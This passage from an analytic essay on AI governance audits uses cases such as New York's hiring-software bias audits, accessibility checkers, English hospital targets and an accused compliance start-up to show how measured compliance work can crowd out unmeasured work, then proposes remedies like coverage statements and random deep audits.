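The catalogue contains much besides tests. Its largest group consists mostly of documents, including 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists, and only 8% of the group contains code or data. Tools are scarce for the start of an audit, when someone has to find out who might be harmed, and for the end, when someone has to get the company to act on the results. Performance tools also have a narrow focus. Ojewale and colleagues found 63 for accuracy and safety, 33 for explaining models and 27 for fairness,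 but only two for qualitative analysis.

A shortage of tools does not show that anyone neglects the work. The recruitment company can interview rejected applicants without special software. Many of the practitioners wanted to do more of the work that had few tools, such as involving affected people, but said they lacked the money, access and guidance. In the model's terms, they were motivated to do this work but got little reward for it. But most of the practitioners were professional auditors or researchers, whom Ojewale and colleagues recruited through their own networks. An engineering team with a launch date may be less motivated.

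The catalogue is also out of date. Companies have since released many automated red-teaming tools for language models, so the share of tools that measure performance has probably grown.

Ojewale and colleagues also warn about "audit washing", in which an audit makes an unethical practice look legitimate. For example, someone could carefully measure the accuracy of software that claims to predict criminality. A good score might distract people from asking whether anyone should use such software at all.

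### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has made one measurable check compulsory for software like the recruitment assistant. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

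The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports. The audits do reveal some disparities, as 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most applicants.

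Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose another 50 people applied for the same job without giving their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 150 (27%) to 90 ÷ 150 (60%), depending on how many of the 50 were selected. The impact ratio would then be between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, though, and when the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

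Some audits measured almost nothing. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this if an employer has too few records. In some of these reports, the auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

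Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law lists. The law requires no figures on age, disability or pregnancy, though applicants can face discrimination because of these too. This gap is consistent with the neglect that critics of testing expect, but does not prove it. Without the law, employers might have published nothing about bias, in which case the law added some measurement without reducing other work. Employers may also examine age or disability privately. Settling the question would require knowing what the same employers did before July 2023.

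Other employers may have responded by avoiding the audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The others did not necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides whether the law applies to its software. That depends partly on how much weight recruiters give the software's score, so two employers with identical software can decide differently.

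Employers have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Publishing a poor ratio could lead to a discrimination claim that costs far more than the fine for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. In the model, the reward for measured work is therefore negative for an employer that expects a bad result.

The city's checks on employers were weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that the city's agency had already checked and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found very few, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.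 DCI Consulting performs bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but it is reporting the Comptroller's finding.

New York's experience is relevant to AI frameworks because it involves real employers and the same kind of software. It is good evidence that organisations can meet a measurable requirement while revealing little, and weaker evidence that they neglect other work as a result.

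### Web accessibility checkers

Web designers have used automated checkers for much longer than AI companies have. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines list criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities, and software can check some of them. *Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six checkers with human experts. No checker covered more than half of the criteria.

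According to a summary of the study, Vigo and colleagues had three experts examine nine pages from three Australian websites, where they found 650 violations. The best automated checker caught 38% of them and the worst caught 14%. The checkers that caught the most also raised more false alarms. Using the best checker for each criterion would have caught 55%, still missing almost 300 violations.

Newer software may do better, but some of the limits come from the criteria themselves. HTML5 Accessibility's *A tools errand* (2025) lists criteria that automated tools cannot fully test. A tool can detect whether an image has a text description, but not whether the description is meaningful. A picture of a train timetable with the description "timetable" would pass, although a blind passenger could not find out from it when the train leaves. A language model could probably catch this mistake, though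 it would need information about why people visit the page.

Vigo and colleagues write that heavy reliance on automated tests often leads people to set aside expert reviews and tests with users. Their experiment measured how much a company would miss if it used only an automated checker, but not how many companies do that. The same kind of experiment would be easy to run on AI tools, though the results would differ. Experts and a red-teaming tool would examine the same AI system, and researchers would count the breaches of a framework that each finds.

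### Hospital targets in England

English hospitals provide stronger evidence about neglect, because researchers could later measure some of the work that nobody had rewarded. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from buyers who could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but more patients died after heart attacks. They concluded that hospitals had let unmeasured quality fall to shorten waiting times.

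In the following decade, the government set maximum waiting times, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had no equally strict regime. They found that waiting times fell in England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left in worse health. Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for harmful side effects of a separate four-hour target for emergency department waits and found none.

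These results fit a model in which neglect depends on circumstances. Health spending rose quickly in the 2000s, so hospitals could hire more staff instead of moving them from other work, which would have reduced the competition between tasks. Doctors and nurses also have strong reasons of their own to care for patients. A compliance team with a shrinking budget and no contact with rejected applicants is probably less able to hire and has less personal motivation to look after those applicants' interests.

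Targets can also lead people to falsify the measurement. English ambulance services had a target of reaching urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence of altered response times in about a third of them (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

The comparison with AI governance is limited because hospitals record deaths, so researchers could go back and check whether care had suffered. If the recruitment company stops consulting applicants, there may be no similar record to examine ten years later.

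### A compliance company accused of faking evidence

An anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions for auditors, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were 100% compliant. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up's accelerator, Y Combinator, quietly dropped it. Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million. Neither the anonymous accusation nor Y Combinator's decision proves that Delve committed fraud.

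If the allegations are true, the clients paid for evidence of work that nobody did, and some may have believed that their controls were in order. That is a different problem from neglect. People have more to gain from faking a measured result when the reward for it is larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case from 1989, when a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

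The case of one accused company can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to distrust a figure of 100% when the company that sells the software also supplies the evidence and finds the auditor.

### Publishing what nobody tested

The easiest remedy is to publish a list of untested requirements beside the test results, as in the coverage statement for the recruitment assistant. Customers can then ask about the gaps, which gives the organisation some incentive to close them. The first version of the list takes perhaps a few days to write, and updates take much less time.

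The larger cost is commercial, because a company that admits to 60 untested requirements may lose a sale to a competitor that has just as many and does not mention them. The list could also become evidence in a lawsuit, as a published bias audit could in New York. Companies are therefore unlikely to publish complete lists unless large customers or regulators require the same list from everyone.

Gerchick and colleagues' recommendations for bias audits would also work for coverage statements. They want a public agency to keep all the audits in one place, a standard format that software can read, and a rule that companies must keep old versions available. In New York, some employers or auditors had overwritten an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. If old versions of a coverage statement were available, a customer could see how long a requirement had stayed on the untested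 list.

### Separate budgets and separate jobs

A company can also stop the two kinds of work from competing for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then offer strong rewards in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. At the recruitment company, a security engineer could earn a bonus for fixing leaks, while a colleague on a fixed salary interviews recruiters and traces where CVs came from.

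The company also needs to protect the second person's time. If automation saves 54 hours per audit, the company could reserve half of them for untested requirements. Otherwise, the finance department may treat the saving as a reason to cut a job.

A company with only one compliance officer cannot divide the job, but it can reserve certain days for work that no test covers. Separation can also do harm when the two kinds of work help each other. The colleague who interviews recruiters may never hear about the three leaked addresses if the engineer's report goes only to the security team. A monthly meeting would fix most of this. Hours spent are also only a rough measure of good work, since someone can spend them all on interviews that lead to no changes.

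### Random deep audits

An assessor could choose a few untested requirements at random each year and examine them thoroughly by interviewing staff, checking records and redoing past decisions. Staff would not know in advance which requirements would be chosen, so they would have a reason to attend to all of them.

The model gives an idea of how large the consequences should be. When the reward for measured work rose from 1 to 1.5, unmeasured work fell from 0.67 to 0.33. An expected reward of 0.25 for each unit of unmeasured work, added to the company's own motivation, would bring it back:

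t2 = (1.25 − 0.5 × 1.5) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

If each requirement has a 10% chance of an audit, the audit's consequence must be worth 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5, or ten times the expected reward. The consequence could be a delayed release or a finding reported to the board and customers, but a memo alone will not be enough.

For the recruitment company, a 10% chance means auditing six of its 60 untested subcategories each year. If each audit takes three working days, that is 18 days a year, compared with 180 to audit all 60. However, a given subcategory has a 59% chance of going five years without an audit (0.9^5). The company should therefore give the most serious ones, such as executive responsibility for AI risk, a higher chance of selection.

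If assessors mostly read policies, staff will learn to write better policies, and the audit will become another measured result that draws effort away from everything else.

### Several results in place of one score

A single compliance score makes neglect easy to miss, because strong test results can hide that everything else is missing. Gerchick and colleagues found a bias audit that relied entirely on test data and had a dashboard showing every result in green. Another auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and none of its published audits reported a failure.

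Organisations should instead report tests, proxies, record checks and untested requirements separately, and never average them. Managers' bonuses should not depend on the test results alone, because that would give managers more reason to favour measured work, even if customers behaved sensibly.

A buyer comparing forty suppliers would like to sort them by one number, and four counts with a list of gaps take longer to read. The buyer could save some of that time by first asking every supplier for evidence on the three or four untested requirements that matter most for the purchase. For a recruitment assistant, these might be who can stop a release, whether applicants agreed to the use of their CVs, and how many planted errors recruiters catch. The buyer would then compare test results only among the suppliers with good answers.
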